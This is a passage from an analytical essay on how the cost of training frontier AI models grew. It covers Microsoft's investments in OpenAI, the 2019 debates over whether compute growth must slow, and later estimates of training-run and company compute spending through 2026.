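At the 2016 list price of $1.15 per GPU per hour, renting 10,000 GPUs for a year would cost about $100 million. V100s were newer and more expensive than the GPUs OpenAI rented in 2016, but even at the old price, five years on this one machine would have taken half of Microsoft's investment.

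Scott compared the project to Formula 1, where car makers develop technology that later reaches ordinary cars. Microsoft planned to offer other Azure customers the same kinds of chips and networks, along with its software for training large models. Microsoft now had the demanding customer that Scott had wanted when he wrote to the board.

### From $1 billion to $13 billion

The partnership grew as OpenAI needed more money. Quartz (2026) gives the size of each investment, and the CMA describes how the terms changed.

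| Date | Microsoft's investment | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | Azure becomes OpenAI's exclusive cloud; only Microsoft commercialises the technology |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | OpenAI may commercialise its technology too |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | Microsoft must build a series of supercomputers, and OpenAI must buy their capacity |

The companies kept the 2021 investment secret until January 2023. During the negotiations, Altman told Microsoft he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". In 2019 OpenAI had said building a product would mean changing its focus. By 2022, according to notes by Mira Murati, then a senior executive, the goal people at OpenAI mentioned most was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that Nadella and Scott needed to see that much revenue before they could justify investing as much as $10 billion more.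 OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Microsoft completed the investment two months later.

Microsoft's money did not give it control of the nonprofit. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 without consulting Microsoft, and Nadella learned of the decision minutes before Altman did. Within a day, Microsoft had prepared a new subsidiary to employ Altman and anyone who followed him, at an estimated cost of $25 billion. Altman returned to OpenAI after five days, once Nadella and other Microsoft executives had privately given their opinions on candidates for the new board. The CMA concluded that Microsoft had been able to materially influence OpenAI's policy since 2019 but had never gained control of it.

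### Nadella's "one-way door"

Nadella called the decision to invest a "one-way door" when he testified in Oakland on 11 May 2026, according to GeekWire. Microsoft could not build two supercomputers, one for itself and one for OpenAI, so it had to take scarce computing power away from its own AI teams. It was also leaving much of its most important research to another company, which he called "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI".

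His testimony suggests that the cash returning through Azure's fees could repay the price of the chips, but could not replace the research that Microsoft's own teams might have done with them. Nadella had worried about this for years. In April 2022, as Microsoft prepared to invest the further $10 billion, he wrote in an email that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM and OpenAI the next Microsoft. IBM had relied on Microsoft for the software in its personal computers, and Microsoft became the more powerful company.

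Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked Nadella about a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board that gave a return of $92 billion on the $13 billion invested. *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (Bloomberg, 2026) treats the figure as a goal. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) explains that it was a "target redemption amount" under the contract, the sum at which Microsoft's share of the profits would stop. The figure therefore shows how much Microsoft could receive if OpenAI did extremely well, but it is weak evidence of how much Microsoft expected.

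The $92 billion figure also puts an upper limit on Microsoft's original return cap, which the companies had kept secret. Across the full $13 billion invested, the cap averaged about 7 times the investment (92 / 13). Even if the later $12 billion had earned only its money back, the original $1 billion could have returned at most $80 billion. Unless the companies lowered Microsoft's cap in 2023, it was below the first investors' cap of 100 times, probably far below.

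The return caps rise 20% a year from 2025, which would double Microsoft's target in just under four years. When Molo remarked that the terms were "not bad", Nadella replied that Molo should write "92" or "zero" or "negative". If the only possible results were $92 billion and nothing, Microsoft needed a 13 / 92 ≈ 14% chance of success to break even on its $13 billion, ignoring the delay before any payout.

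Microsoft's $1 billion investment in 2019 was much more speculative than its $10 billion investment, which it completed after ChatGPT had become a success. The full cost was also more than $13 billion. Michael Wetter, who worked on Microsoft's investments and acquisitions, testified that its total spending related to OpenAI, including data centres and the cost of running OpenAI's services, would exceed $100 billion by June 2026.

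## What the warnings and the investments each implied

Microsoft announced its investment in OpenAI eleven days after Pesenti said that companies were reaching the most they could afford for one experiment. An investor could have agreed with Pesenti that tenfold growth had to end and still have put money into OpenAI, because the two sides disagreed about only some claims.

### Who claimed what

The next table sorts the main positions under three claims: that growth this fast cannot last (the rate claim), that companies are near the most they can or will spend on a training run (the level claim), and that a larger run would not be worth its cost (the value claim).

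| | Rate claim | Level claim | Value claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pesenti | Accepted | Accepted, at $100 million by December 2019 | Left open, though he said more compute still helped |
| Rao | Accepted for existing chips only | Left open | Assumed to be false |
| Carey | Accepted | Put the ceiling at $20 billion for a company | Left open |
| Garfinkel | Accepted | Relied on Carey | Leaned towards accepting |
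| OpenAI | Denied for the next few years | Denied | Denied |
| Microsoft | Left open | Left open | Denied, mainly for the sake of its own products and cloud |

Only OpenAI rejected all three claims, and it rejected the rate claim less firmly than its critics assumed. Its forecast in *AI and compute* was conditional: the trend could last several more years "if sufficient economic incentive exists". In *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, his 2018 written statement to Congress, Brockman said that OpenAI expected the trend to continue, and pointed to more than 45 startups building AI computers. But for the next five years he promised only "substantial increases in compute each year", a weaker claim than the spoken remark that Carey quoted. Compute that tripled every year would fit both Brockman's written promise and Pesenti's prediction that growth would "go slower".

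Brockman also appeared at the conference where Pesenti spoke in July, and cited the same tenfold figure. VentureBeat reported that he called compute the most important driver of AI progress in seven years and compared its growth to a phone battery whose life increases from one day to 800 years in five years, then to 100 million years in another five. Brockman meant to show how much had changed, but the comparison supports Pesenti's argument just as well, since nobody would expect a battery to keep improving like that.

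Rao's position was the most conditional. Intel wrote in its press release that customers' most advanced training needs required performance to double every 3.5 months, and that such breakthroughs would "only happen with a portfolio of AI solutions like Intel's". Intel was selling products to support that growth, so it could hardly tell customers that the growth was impossible.

### How long a budget lasts

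If a run costs C dollars now and the cost grows g times a year, it reaches a budget of B dollars after t years:

C × g^t = B, so t = log(B / C) / log(g)

Take a run that costs $5 million, in the middle of the "seven figures" Pesenti mentioned in December 2019.

| Budget | Cost grows 10 times a year | Cost grows 2.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 1.3 years | 3.3 years |
| $1 billion | 2.3 years | 5.8 years |
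| $10 billion | 3.3 years | 8.3 years |
| $100 billion | 4.3 years | 10.8 years |

A thousandfold increase in budget would sustain the trend for only three more years if costs grew tenfold a year, and for about seven and a half if they grew 2.5 times a year. A spending limit that is far off in dollars can therefore be close in years. Even Carey's generous $20 billion ceiling was only about four years away.

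Around the start of 2022, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) extended this calculation and found that, if the price of computing stayed the same, a training run on OpenAI's trend line would cost more than US GDP by June 2026. If prices halved every four years, the date would move to November 2026. Even if they halved every two years, it would move only to May 2027. No company has attempted a training run anywhere near that expensive.

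CSET also compared the trend with the supply of chips. If the trend continued, by December 2025 a single training run would need every AI chip in every data centre for three years. If there were ten times as many chips as CSET estimated, that would happen a year later.

CSET did not accept Pesenti's limit. It estimated that a model a hundred times larger than GPT-3 would cost about $200 million to train, and that one with 100 trillion parameters would cost more than $2 billion, which it thought a government could easily afford.

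The formula also works in reverse. To find the growth rate that takes a run to a given budget in a given time:

g = (B / C)^(1/t)

For the cost of a run to rise from $5 million to $10 billion in five years, it has to multiply by 2,000^(1/5) ≈ 4.6 each year. Computing would also get 1.2 to 1.8 times cheaper each year on Carey's two price trends, so the compute used would multiply by 5.5 to 8.1 each year. Even that growth, which is slower than the trend Pesenti called impossible, would require all the billions OpenAI was trying to raise. If OpenAI's plan succeeded, Pesenti could still be right about the rate, but his December claim that nobody could afford costs of nine or ten figures would be wrong.

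### Fixed budgets and growing ones

The two sides disagreed so widely about the limit because they had different ideas of where the money would come from. *On AI and Compute*, the forum post of March 2019, mentions both possibilities. Companies might keep their research budgets roughly constant and have to fund larger runs by cutting other research, which managers would be reluctant to do. Or they might keep raising them, as Amazon and Google were doing at the time.

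Raising the total at an ordinary pace would have changed little. If the budget itself grows h times a year, the cost catches up with it after:

t = log(B / C) / log(g / h)

For a $5 million run and a budget that starts at $100 million, this gives:

| Growth of the budget | Cost grows 10 times a year | Cost grows 2.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 years | 3.3 years |
| 20% a year | 1.4 years | 4.1 years |
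| Doubles every year | 1.9 years | 13.4 years |

If the cost of training runs grew tenfold a year, a company that raised its research budget by 20% a year, which is fast for a large business, could keep up for only about six weeks longer than one with a fixed budget. The budget would have to grow nearly as fast as the cost to make a large difference, and a company has no reason to double its spending every year unless it expects each run to bring in far more than the last.

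A company that sells shares or borrows against a training run's future earnings treats the run more like a factory than like part of the year's research spending. Facebook could budget in the ordinary way because a profitable business already funded its laboratory. OpenAI could not, because planning around the donations it already had would have meant giving up on large runs. It therefore had more reason than Facebook, which had more money, to believe that budgets would grow.

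Altman's language in October 2019 fits this way of thinking. Vanian reports that he said of software that learns, "We figured out how to do it", and likened this to "figuring out how to go to the moon". On that view, the science is mostly done and an expensive engineering project remains. Carey puts NASA's spending at the height of the Apollo programme at about 0.5% of US GDP a year, which would have been about $100 billion in 2018. Altman was not asking for anything like that much, but the US government based the Apollo budget on what it would cost to reach the moon, not on what it had previously spent on rockets.

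OpenAI later took the idea of a growing budget much further. By November 2025, it had committed about $1.4 trillion to computing capacity while reportedly bringing in about $13 billion a year in revenue, according to Fortune (2025). At that rate, the commitments equaled more than a century of revenue. OpenAI could meet them only if its revenue grew enormously or investors continued to believe that it would.

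### When a larger run is worth its cost

An investor should pay for a run if the expected gain is greater than the cost. For a run that costs C, this means:

s × r × k × V + D > C

- s is the chance that the larger run produces a much better model
- r is the chance that customers will pay for the improvement
- k is the share of the resulting profit that the developer keeps from its rivals
- V is the total profit if all goes well
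- D is the loss the investor expects to avoid by not leaving the technology to a rival

Suppose an investor puts s at 50%, r at 40% and k at 25%. Their product is 5%, so if D is zero, a $1 billion run is worthwhile only if the profit V is more than $20 billion. Suppose the investor also owns a business that earns $10 billion a year, and thinks the run would remove a 5% risk of losing a year's earnings to a better-equipped competitor. D is then $500 million, which halves the threshold for V to $10 billion.

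An investor in scaling has to believe that a larger run is worth its extra cost compared with a smaller one. On a curve like the one from Facebook's Instagram experiment, where each step costs about ten times as much as the last, an investor who keeps paying must expect each step to be worth about ten times as much. That is hard to believe about labelling photographs, but easier to believe about tasks where a system becomes useful only when it is very reliable. For example, a program that writes code is almost worthless if it makes a mistake in every line, but could do much of a programmer's job if it rarely made one.

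AGI is the largest threshold of this kind. Garfinkel wrote that anyone basing a forecast on it would have to estimate how much compute a system needs to match the human brain, show that this much will become available before the growth ends, and show that having it is nearly enough to train systems that can do a large part of what people do. He thought it would be very difficult to make a convincing case for all three.

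The reward OpenAI envisioned was large enough to justify a big investment even if the chance of success was tiny. In his testimony, Brockman raised the possibility that AGI would produce the value of "100 Microsofts or more". Microsoft was worth about $1 trillion in 2019, so a $10 billion project would break even at a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, if the investor kept all the proceeds. The weakness of this argument is that it would justify almost any budget. Nobody could tell whether the true chance was 1 in 10,000 or a thousand times more or less, and Brockman told Congress that OpenAI did not know whether the coming growth in compute, with near-term improvements in algorithms, would be enough for AGI.

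A commenter on alexlyzhov's 2021 forum post wrote, "For AI to take off it has to pay for itself." The commenter asked what anyone had earned from GPT-3 to cover the $5 million to $12 million it may have cost, and added that an even larger model would need to bring in revenue or serve an experiment in which size mattered.

A person can also accept everything OpenAI believed about scaling and still think it was spending too much. *AI and compute* lists Dario Amodei as its first author, and he later became chief executive of Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. According to Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI’s Plan To Win*, Amodei has described OpenAI's spending as "YOLOing", slang for taking reckless risks. Anthropic trains very large models too, so he was presumably objecting to how much OpenAI had staked on future revenue, though as a competitor he also had an interest in criticizing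 OpenAI.

### What to work on

If Pesenti was right about the limit, researchers should have put most of their effort into getting more from the same compute. They were already having some success. CSET notes that by 2018 a network could match AlexNet's 2012 performance with only 1/25 of the operations. But over about the same period, the compute behind the largest systems had grown 300,000-fold. Efficiency had doubled about 4.6 times, while compute had doubled about 18 times. To keep up the old pace of progress without more compute, researchers would have had to improve efficiency several times faster than before. CSET therefore recommended that governments spend on training and attracting researchers as well as on computers.

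Rao's diagnosis implied a need for better chips and faster links between them, while OpenAI's implied a need for larger machines and engineers who could make thousands of chips work on one model. In March 2019, OpenAI said it had "decided to scale much faster than we'd planned".

Despite the argument between their supporters, these programmes overlapped, because even a laboratory that cared only about scale depended on someone's small experiments to find a design worth scaling. OpenAI's *AI and compute* ended with a list of important recent results that had needed little computing. One was the transformer, the network design used by BERT, GPT-2 and T5. Google trained it in 2017 with 0.089 petaflop/s-days, while AlphaGo Zero used about 1,860, roughly 21,000 times as much.

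Greater efficiency may not reduce spending on compute. When the Chinese company DeepSeek trained strong models with relatively little computing, many commentators expected demand for AI chips to fall. Epoch AI argued instead that better algorithms probably lead companies to spend more on compute. Suppose a new method makes a model four times cheaper to train. A company that wants only that model saves three-quarters of the cost. A company that thinks a better model would sell can spend the same money on a run with four times the effective compute, and may even spend more, because each dollar now buys a larger improvement. Spending therefore depends on whether a company has a fixed goal or sets its budget by expected returns, the same difference that divided Facebook from OpenAI.

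### Who would lead

Pesenti's level claim implied that spending would soon stop determining who was ahead. Facebook, Google and a few others would all reach the same limit, and poorer laboratories would gradually catch up as computing became cheaper. *On AI and Compute* predicted something similar after the trend ended, with falling prices "slowly widening the pool of actors". For a university with $1 million to match an experiment that cost $100 million in 2019, prices would have to fall a hundredfold, which would take 8 years on the faster of Carey's price trends and 24 on the slower.

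If budgets could grow, the laboratories that could raise the most money or already owned the machines would lead. Kahn pointed out in 2019 that many corporate laboratories belonged to companies with large cloud businesses and did not have to pay market rates for servers. To keep up, an independent laboratory had to find a partner with data centres, as OpenAI did.

OpenAI suggested that governments should consider giving more money to academic AI research because some AI research was becoming expensive. CSET doubted that public funding could match the computing power of the major research centres, and wanted the owners of the largest models to let other researchers use them. It recognised that wider access could also help people who wanted to misuse the models. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the share of the world's AI supercomputers owned by governments and universities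 has since fallen.

### Opposite forecasts from the same trend

The forum debate over *AI and compute* was about whether people should expect powerful AI sooner or later than they had thought. To illustrate Garfinkel's case for expecting less progress, suppose someone in 2018 had assumed that compute was growing in line with Moore's law. On Brockman's figures, that would have meant a twelvefold rise since 2012, or about 1.1 tenfold steps. The actual rise was 300,000-fold, or about 5.5 steps. Since the observed progress was the same either way, each tenfold step had produced only about a fifth as much progress as this person had supposed.

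Garfinkel compared AI with drug research, where companies have spent exponentially more while producing new drugs at about the same rate. People in that industry worry about this rising spending, and he saw no obvious reason to see rising spending as good news in AI.

*On AI and Compute* treats a system's capability as its compute multiplied by the quality of its algorithms. On this view, if AI systems will soon have as much compute as a human brain, poor returns so far matter less, because even mediocre algorithms might achieve a great deal at that scale. One commenter preferred to extrapolate from the progress that researchers could see. The post's author replied that Garfinkel would be right if there were a good measure of the distance to human-level AI and a record of how fast researchers had been closing it, but no such measure existed.

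To set a target for training compute, Carey took the median of published estimates for simulating a brain, 10^18 operations per second, and multiplied it by 18 years, the time a person takes to grow up. The result is about 6.6 million petaflop/s-days, some 3,500 times the compute used to train AlphaGo Zero in 2017. How soon a training run could reach that amount depends heavily on which of the warnings was right.

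| What happens after 2017 | Growth in compute | Time to reach Carey's target | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's trend continues | 10 times a year | 3.5 years | 2021 |
| Growth slows but spending still rises | 4 times a year | 5.9 years | 2023 |
| Spending stops rising and prices fall fast | 1.78 times a year | 14 years | about 2032 |
| Spending stops rising and prices fall slowly | 1.21 times a year | 43 years | 2060 |

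If spending could keep growing, but only more slowly, the projected date would move back by a couple of years. If spending had already reached its limit, the date would move back by ten or forty years. Journalists who reported that AI was about to "hit the wall" were relying on the second claim, which had much weaker support.

Carey's target is extremely uncertain, because the estimates he cites for a brain run from 3 × 10^13 to 10^25 operations per second. At the bottom of that range, 18 years comes to about 200 petaflop/s-days. AlphaGo Zero had already used nine times that and could only play Go, so either the low estimates are wrong or compute is far from sufficient. This counts against *On AI and Compute*, which favoured the lower estimates and concluded that runs would pass the target within a year or so.

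### Spending as evidence of belief

Microsoft's $1 billion investment shows that its leaders thought the deal was worth its price, but it is much weaker evidence of what they thought would happen. It therefore doesn't automatically deserve more weight than Pesenti's remarks at a conference, even if people are more careful with money than with words.

The first investors in OpenAI could break even with a 1% chance of the full payout. Microsoft could expect some of its money back as cloud fees, and it was afraid of falling further behind Google. These factors made the investments reasonable at lower odds of success, so the investments are weaker evidence that the investors expected to succeed.

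In an August 2019 essay on the World Summit AI blog, Gary Marcus questioned whether DeepMind's favourite technique would lead to AGI but still considered the investment sensible. He thought that $500 million a year "isn't a huge bet" for Alphabet, Google's parent company, which depended on AI for much of its business. The sum was about 0.5% of Alphabet's annual revenue of about $100 billion. If the technique failed, Alphabet would still have DeepMind's hundreds of employees with PhDs, who could turn to another approach.

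A rough calculation shows how much the investor's other motives matter. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that a company's leaders believe in scaling. The company has a cloud business and a frightening rival, so it would invest with a probability of 80% if its leaders believed and 60% if they did not. Once it invests, the chance that they believe rises only slightly:

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 36%

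Now take an investor who cares only about profit, and who would invest with a probability of 20% as a believer and 4% as a doubter:

(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.04) ≈ 68%

The probabilities are invented, but they show why a small investment can be better evidence than a large one. Khosla's $50 million is probably stronger evidence of belief in OpenAI than Microsoft's $1 billion, even though he also wanted to see another AI effort in the West.

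A decision not to invest is just as hard to interpret. Facebook could have paid for a $100 million training run in 2019 but apparently chose not to. It may have expected scaling to fail, or it could equally have expected scaling to succeed at something Facebook had no use for.

The public statements are no easier to take at face value. Rao was selling chips, Altman and Brockman were raising money, and Pesenti praised cheap research on the day Facebook announced Pluribus. Private statements are usually better evidence, especially when they embarrass the speaker. Scott (2019), for example, admitted privately to Nadella and Gates that he had been wrong to dismiss the leading laboratories. Sutskever's 2017 emails about hardware are less convincing, because he was writing to Musk, OpenAI's largest donor.

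Pesenti probably meant it when he said Facebook was close to its limit, since saying so did not help the company's reputation as a leader in AI. But he had special knowledge only of what Facebook would pay for an experiment, not of what investors would pay if they expected AGI, an idea he did not believe in.

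## What happened to spending on compute after 2019

Growth slowed, as Pesenti had predicted, but investors were willing to pay for far more compute than he thought anyone could afford.

### What the largest training runs cost

Developers rarely publish what they spend on a training run, so almost every figure is an outsider's estimate, and these estimates cover different costs. For example, Cottier and colleagues estimate that the final training run for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, used up $40 million worth of hardware and energy. If they also count the hardware used up on experiments, the figure is $90 million. Buying the machines for the final run would have cost $800 million.

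In the four projects that Cottier and colleagues studied most closely, computing hardware made up between 47% and 64% of the full cost. Most of the rest was pay for researchers and engineers, including equity. At those proportions, GPT-4, with $90 million of hardware, would have cost between $140 million and $190 million to develop.

| Model | Released | Estimated cost | What the estimate includes |
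|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | $4 million | Hardware used up in the final run and experiments |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $40 million | Hardware used up in the final run, and energy |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $90 million | Hardware used up in the final run and experiments |
| Gemini Ultra (Google) | December 2023 | $30 million | Hardware used up in the final run, and energy |
| GPT-4.5 | Early 2025 | $130 million to $1.2 billion | Rent of the chips for the final run |
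| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | $490 million | Probably hardware and energy for the training run |

From GPT-3 to GPT-4, the hardware used up over the whole project rose more than twentyfold in less than three years, or about threefold a year. This is the one measure the two models have in common.

The range for GPT-4.5 comes from inputs that Epoch AI published. It thinks that OpenAI used between 40,000 and 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, and that each chip cost $1.50 to $3 an hour to rent:

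40,000 × 90 days × 24 hours × $1.50 ≈ $130 million

100,000 × 165 days × 24 hours × $3 ≈ $1.2 billion

Both ends of the range are unlikely, because the inputs would have to be all low or all high. A figure near $400 million is more plausible, and it fits Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI spent about $500 million in 2024 on the final runs of all the models it released.

Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 cost about $490 million to train, more than nine times its estimate for Meta's Llama 3, according to *Grok 4 was one of the most expensive AI models to train*. The Llama 3 estimate is therefore less than $55 million.

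Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the cost of the most expensive known training run in Epoch AI's database up to July 2026. After adjusting for inflation, the record has grown roughly tenfold since GPT-4 and is still in the hundreds of millions of dollars. These estimates spread the price of the hardware over its useful life, as Cottier and colleagues do.

The true record may well be higher, because outsiders can estimate a run's cost only if they know roughly which chips the developer used and for how long. Cottier and colleagues projected that the largest run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. They also cite Amodei, who said in 2024 that developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single run that year and up to $10 billion within the following two years.

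### Growth slowed, but not to a crawl

Pesenti's safest prediction was that compute could not keep growing tenfold a year. OpenAI had estimated a doubling time of 3.4 months from fifteen systems, the last of which were DeepMind's game programs of 2017. Researchers later examined 93 systems released between September 2012 and February 2022 and found a doubling time of 5.7 months, or about 4.3-fold growth a year.

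| Systems | Period | Number | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's selection | 2012 to 2017 | 15 | 3.4 months |
| Larger collection | 2012 to 2017 | 31 | 3.7 months |
| Larger collection | End of 2017 to February 2022 | 62 | 4.5 months |
| Larger collection | 2012 to February 2022 | 93 | 5.7 months |
| Very large systems only | End of 2017 to February 2022 | 15 | 8.7 months |

The four extra years explain much more of the difference than the larger sample does. Over OpenAI's own period, the new collection gives almost the same result as the old one.

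The doubling time for the whole period, 5.7 months, is longer than in either half because there is a break between the halves. The line that best fits the first half ends at about 10^21 FLOP, while the line for the second half starts at about 5 × 10^19, twenty times lower. DeepMind's Go programs pull up the end of the first line, and most of the systems that came next were much smaller. A single line through all 93 systems has to climb less steeply to fit both groups.

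The researchers preferred to treat the very large systems, which began to appear in late 2015, as a separate group. With those set apart, the compute used by ordinary systems grew at nearly the same rate before and after 2017, doubling every 4.5 months and then every 4.2 months. For the very large systems, compute grew by a factor of only about 2.6 a year after 2017. On this reading, OpenAI had fitted one trend line to two groups, and the line was steep partly because of the jump between them. In the same data, no system used more compute than AlphaGo Zero until August 2021, almost four years after DeepMind announced it.

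The trend in the largest training runs had therefore already broken by 2019, when Pesenti gave his warnings, seemingly because nobody had a good enough reason to pay for larger ones. Companies had not run out of money, which is how Carey expected the trend to end. The largest run at the time had cost a few million dollars, and Google could easily have paid for one a hundred times larger.

Language models supplied the reason, and growth picked up again. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, puts growth in the compute behind the most advanced language models at five times a year since 2020. It puts growth in training costs at 3.5 times a year. The two rates fit together, because the performance of AI chips per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023:

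3.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5.2

Cottier and colleagues' lower rate, 2.4 times a year, covers all kinds of models from 2016 to 2023. It rises to about 3 if they leave out models trained on TPUs, whose cost is hard to estimate because Google does not sell them.

Individual training runs show a similar trend. Epoch AI lists Grok 4's as the largest known, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is 2,500 times as much compute as AlphaStar used in 2019, which works out to growth of about 3.7 times a year for six years. Growth of ten times a year would have produced a millionfold increase over the same period.

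Pesenti was right about the rate, and Brockman was wrong to tell Congress that the trend would continue for five more years. But if companies had already been spending as much as they could, as Pesenti believed, compute would have grown by a factor of only 1.2 to 1.8 a year, in step with falling prices. It grew much faster because spending kept rising. Researchers also learned to get better models out of the same compute.

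### The $100 million limit

In December 2019 Pesenti said that an experiment would not cost nine or ten figures. Whether GPT-4 proved him wrong depends on what he meant by an experiment. Its final training run probably cost less than $100 million, even at rental prices, which are about twice the cost of owning the hardware. The whole project, including staff, cost more than $100 million.

GPT-4.5 is a much clearer case. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained it between May and September 2024, and even with the lowest inputs, renting the compute for the final run would have cost more than $100 million. Grok 4 cost nearly five times that amount. By any reasonable definition of an experiment, companies had spent more than $100 million on one within six years of the interview.

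The timing roughly matches the slower growth rate of 2.4 times a year. At that rate, the cost of the runs Pesenti described in December 2019 would have reached $100 million between mid-2022 and early 2025.

Whether costs have reached ten figures is harder to judge. Poleg's record had not reached $1 billion by July 2026, and the GPT-4.5 estimate reaches that amount only if every input is near its maximum. A developer may have passed $1 billion without outsiders being able to tell. Pesenti's reason, that "nobody can afford that", has held up less well than his prediction, because several companies now spend more than $1 billion on compute every month.

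### OpenAI's compute bill

Brockman gave an unusually long view of one company's spending when he testified in May 2026. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says* (2026) reports that he put OpenAI's computing costs at roughly $30 million in 2017 and said the company expected to spend $50 billion in 2026. The growth over those nine years was:

$50 billion / $30 million ≈ 1,700

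1,700^(1/9) ≈ 2.3 times a year

In 2018, OpenAI's trend implied that costs were growing at least 6.5-fold a year. At that rate, $30 million in 2017 would have grown to about $600 trillion by 2026, several times the yearly output of the world economy. A 1,700-fold increase in spending, far more than Pesenti thought possible, would still leave it more than 10,000 times below the old trend.

These totals cover the whole company, so they are a poor guide to the cost of any one training run. They include research, failed attempts and the cost of answering users' questions, which hardly existed in 2017. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and training and $1.8 billion on running its models for customers. It attributes only about a tenth of the $5 billion to the final training runs of released models, and the rest to test runs, basic research, making artificial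 training data and other work.

Cottier and colleagues put the compute for developing a model at no more than about four times that of its final run, which is lower than the ratio of ten to one, but they counted only work towards a particular model. OpenAI's total also includes general research and preparation for models that it had not yet released. The 2024 figures are also uncertain, because they come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September and include projections for the rest of the year.

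If OpenAI still divided its spending in 2026 as it did in 2024, about 7% of its $50 billion, or $3.7 billion, would go to final training runs. Even if that were spread over several models, one run could easily cost more than $1 billion. But the share may have changed a lot, because OpenAI has many more users to serve.

OpenAI's spending on compute also grew faster as the sums became larger, although growth should slow as a company approaches the most it can afford. Its spending grew by a factor of 2.2 a year from $30 million in 2017 to about $6.8 billion in 2024, and the planned $50 billion in 2026 would mean growth by a factor of 2.7 a year from 2024.

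Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute has grown fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

### What Pesenti's own company went on to spend

Facebook, now Meta, also went far past the limit. The company forecast capital spending of $135 billion to $145 billion for 2026, including some payments on leased equipment (EconoTimes, *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains*, 2026). At that pace, Meta spends $100 million about every six hours. Its capital spending in the third quarter was nearly double that of a year earlier (Gerut, *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, 2026).

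Capital spending pays for data centres and machines that Meta can use for years, so it is not comparable with the cost of a single experiment. Much of the equipment is also not used to train large models. Epoch AI is unsure how Meta divides its compute between its Superintelligence Labs and other uses of AI.

Even so, the scale of Meta's plans is hard to reconcile with Pesenti's description of the company. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion data centre to have as much computing capacity as 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known AI data centre in November 2026, had the capacity of 1.5 million H100s.

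Meta could pay for this partly because its old business had grown. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $64.6 billion, almost four times what Facebook earned in the last quarter of 2018, and advertising revenue was still growing by 26% a year. But the sums Meta was willing to put into AI grew far more than its revenue. The main change was in the company's goals. Pesenti had not believed in AGI, but by 2025 Meta had a laboratory with "superintelligence" in its name.

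Meta has also reached a spending limit. Its free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital spending, was minus $2.12 billion in the third quarter. AI was not the only cause, because large legal settlements also reduced its profits. Still, Meta was investing at least as much as its business brought in, and would have to draw on savings or borrow to spend much more. Pesenti was right that even a very rich company has such a limit, but he put it about a thousand times too low, if his $100 million experiment is compared with a year of Meta's capital spending.

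### Chips, memory and power

Rao had warned in November 2019 of a "breaking point" in hardware and memory. Growth depended on new chips, as he had predicted, though they were mainly Nvidia's. The 49% yearly gain in performance per dollar lies between the two price trends that Carey had used in 2018. Epoch AI finds that the gain was uneven, with almost no improvement until mid-2024, after which performance per dollar roughly doubled as customers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

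Memory remained a problem, but companies became able to solve it by spending more. By May 2026, high-bandwidth memory, the fast kind that holds a model's parameters during training, accounted for 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52% in early 2024. The network that connects the servers is also expensive, accounting for about 17% of the hardware and energy cost of a large training run, according to Cottier and colleagues.

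Developers also trained for longer. OpenAI appears to have trained GPT-4.5 for at least nine times as long as the ten-day runs that Sutskever favoured in 2017. A longer run gets more compute from the same machines, so Sutskever's rule that ten times the compute requires ten times as many chips, or faster ones, no longer held.

Power became a larger problem, as Intel's Carey Kloss had feared. The largest AI data centres now use nearly a gigawatt, enough for about a million American homes. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre of that size costs $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to operate. In 2017, Sutskever hoped that less than $10 billion of hardware would be enough for AGI.

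Chip supply may slow growth in the coming years. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. If the compute used for the largest runs keeps growing fivefold a year, their share of the new chips will double every year. A share of 1% would reach 64% in six years.

More money might speed up chip production, but Epoch AI notes that capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year. It says a much faster build-out would require "dramatic economic changes". A claim like Pesenti's about the rate of growth is therefore reasonable again, though spending is now thousands of times higher.

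### Who paid

Cloud companies paid first for the chips and buildings, because OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent the rest. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts the combined capital spending of the largest technology companies at $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, up from $140.6 billion in the previous quarter, and projects more than $1 trillion for 2027.

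Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and Oracle had long been able to cover such spending with cash from their existing businesses. In June, Epoch AI calculated that their combined capital spending was on course to exceed that cash in the third quarter of 2026. After that, the five companies as a group would have to use savings, borrow, or raise money in other ways.

Lenders then began to fund compute as well. In November 2025, Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in American data centres, although its annualised revenue was then less than $9 billion. Facebook's research budget in 2019 could not have covered spending on that scale. Epoch AI has since traced nearly $50 billion of debt connected with Anthropic's plan. Lenders agreed to much of it in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply, because they expected large models to earn the revenue to repay it.

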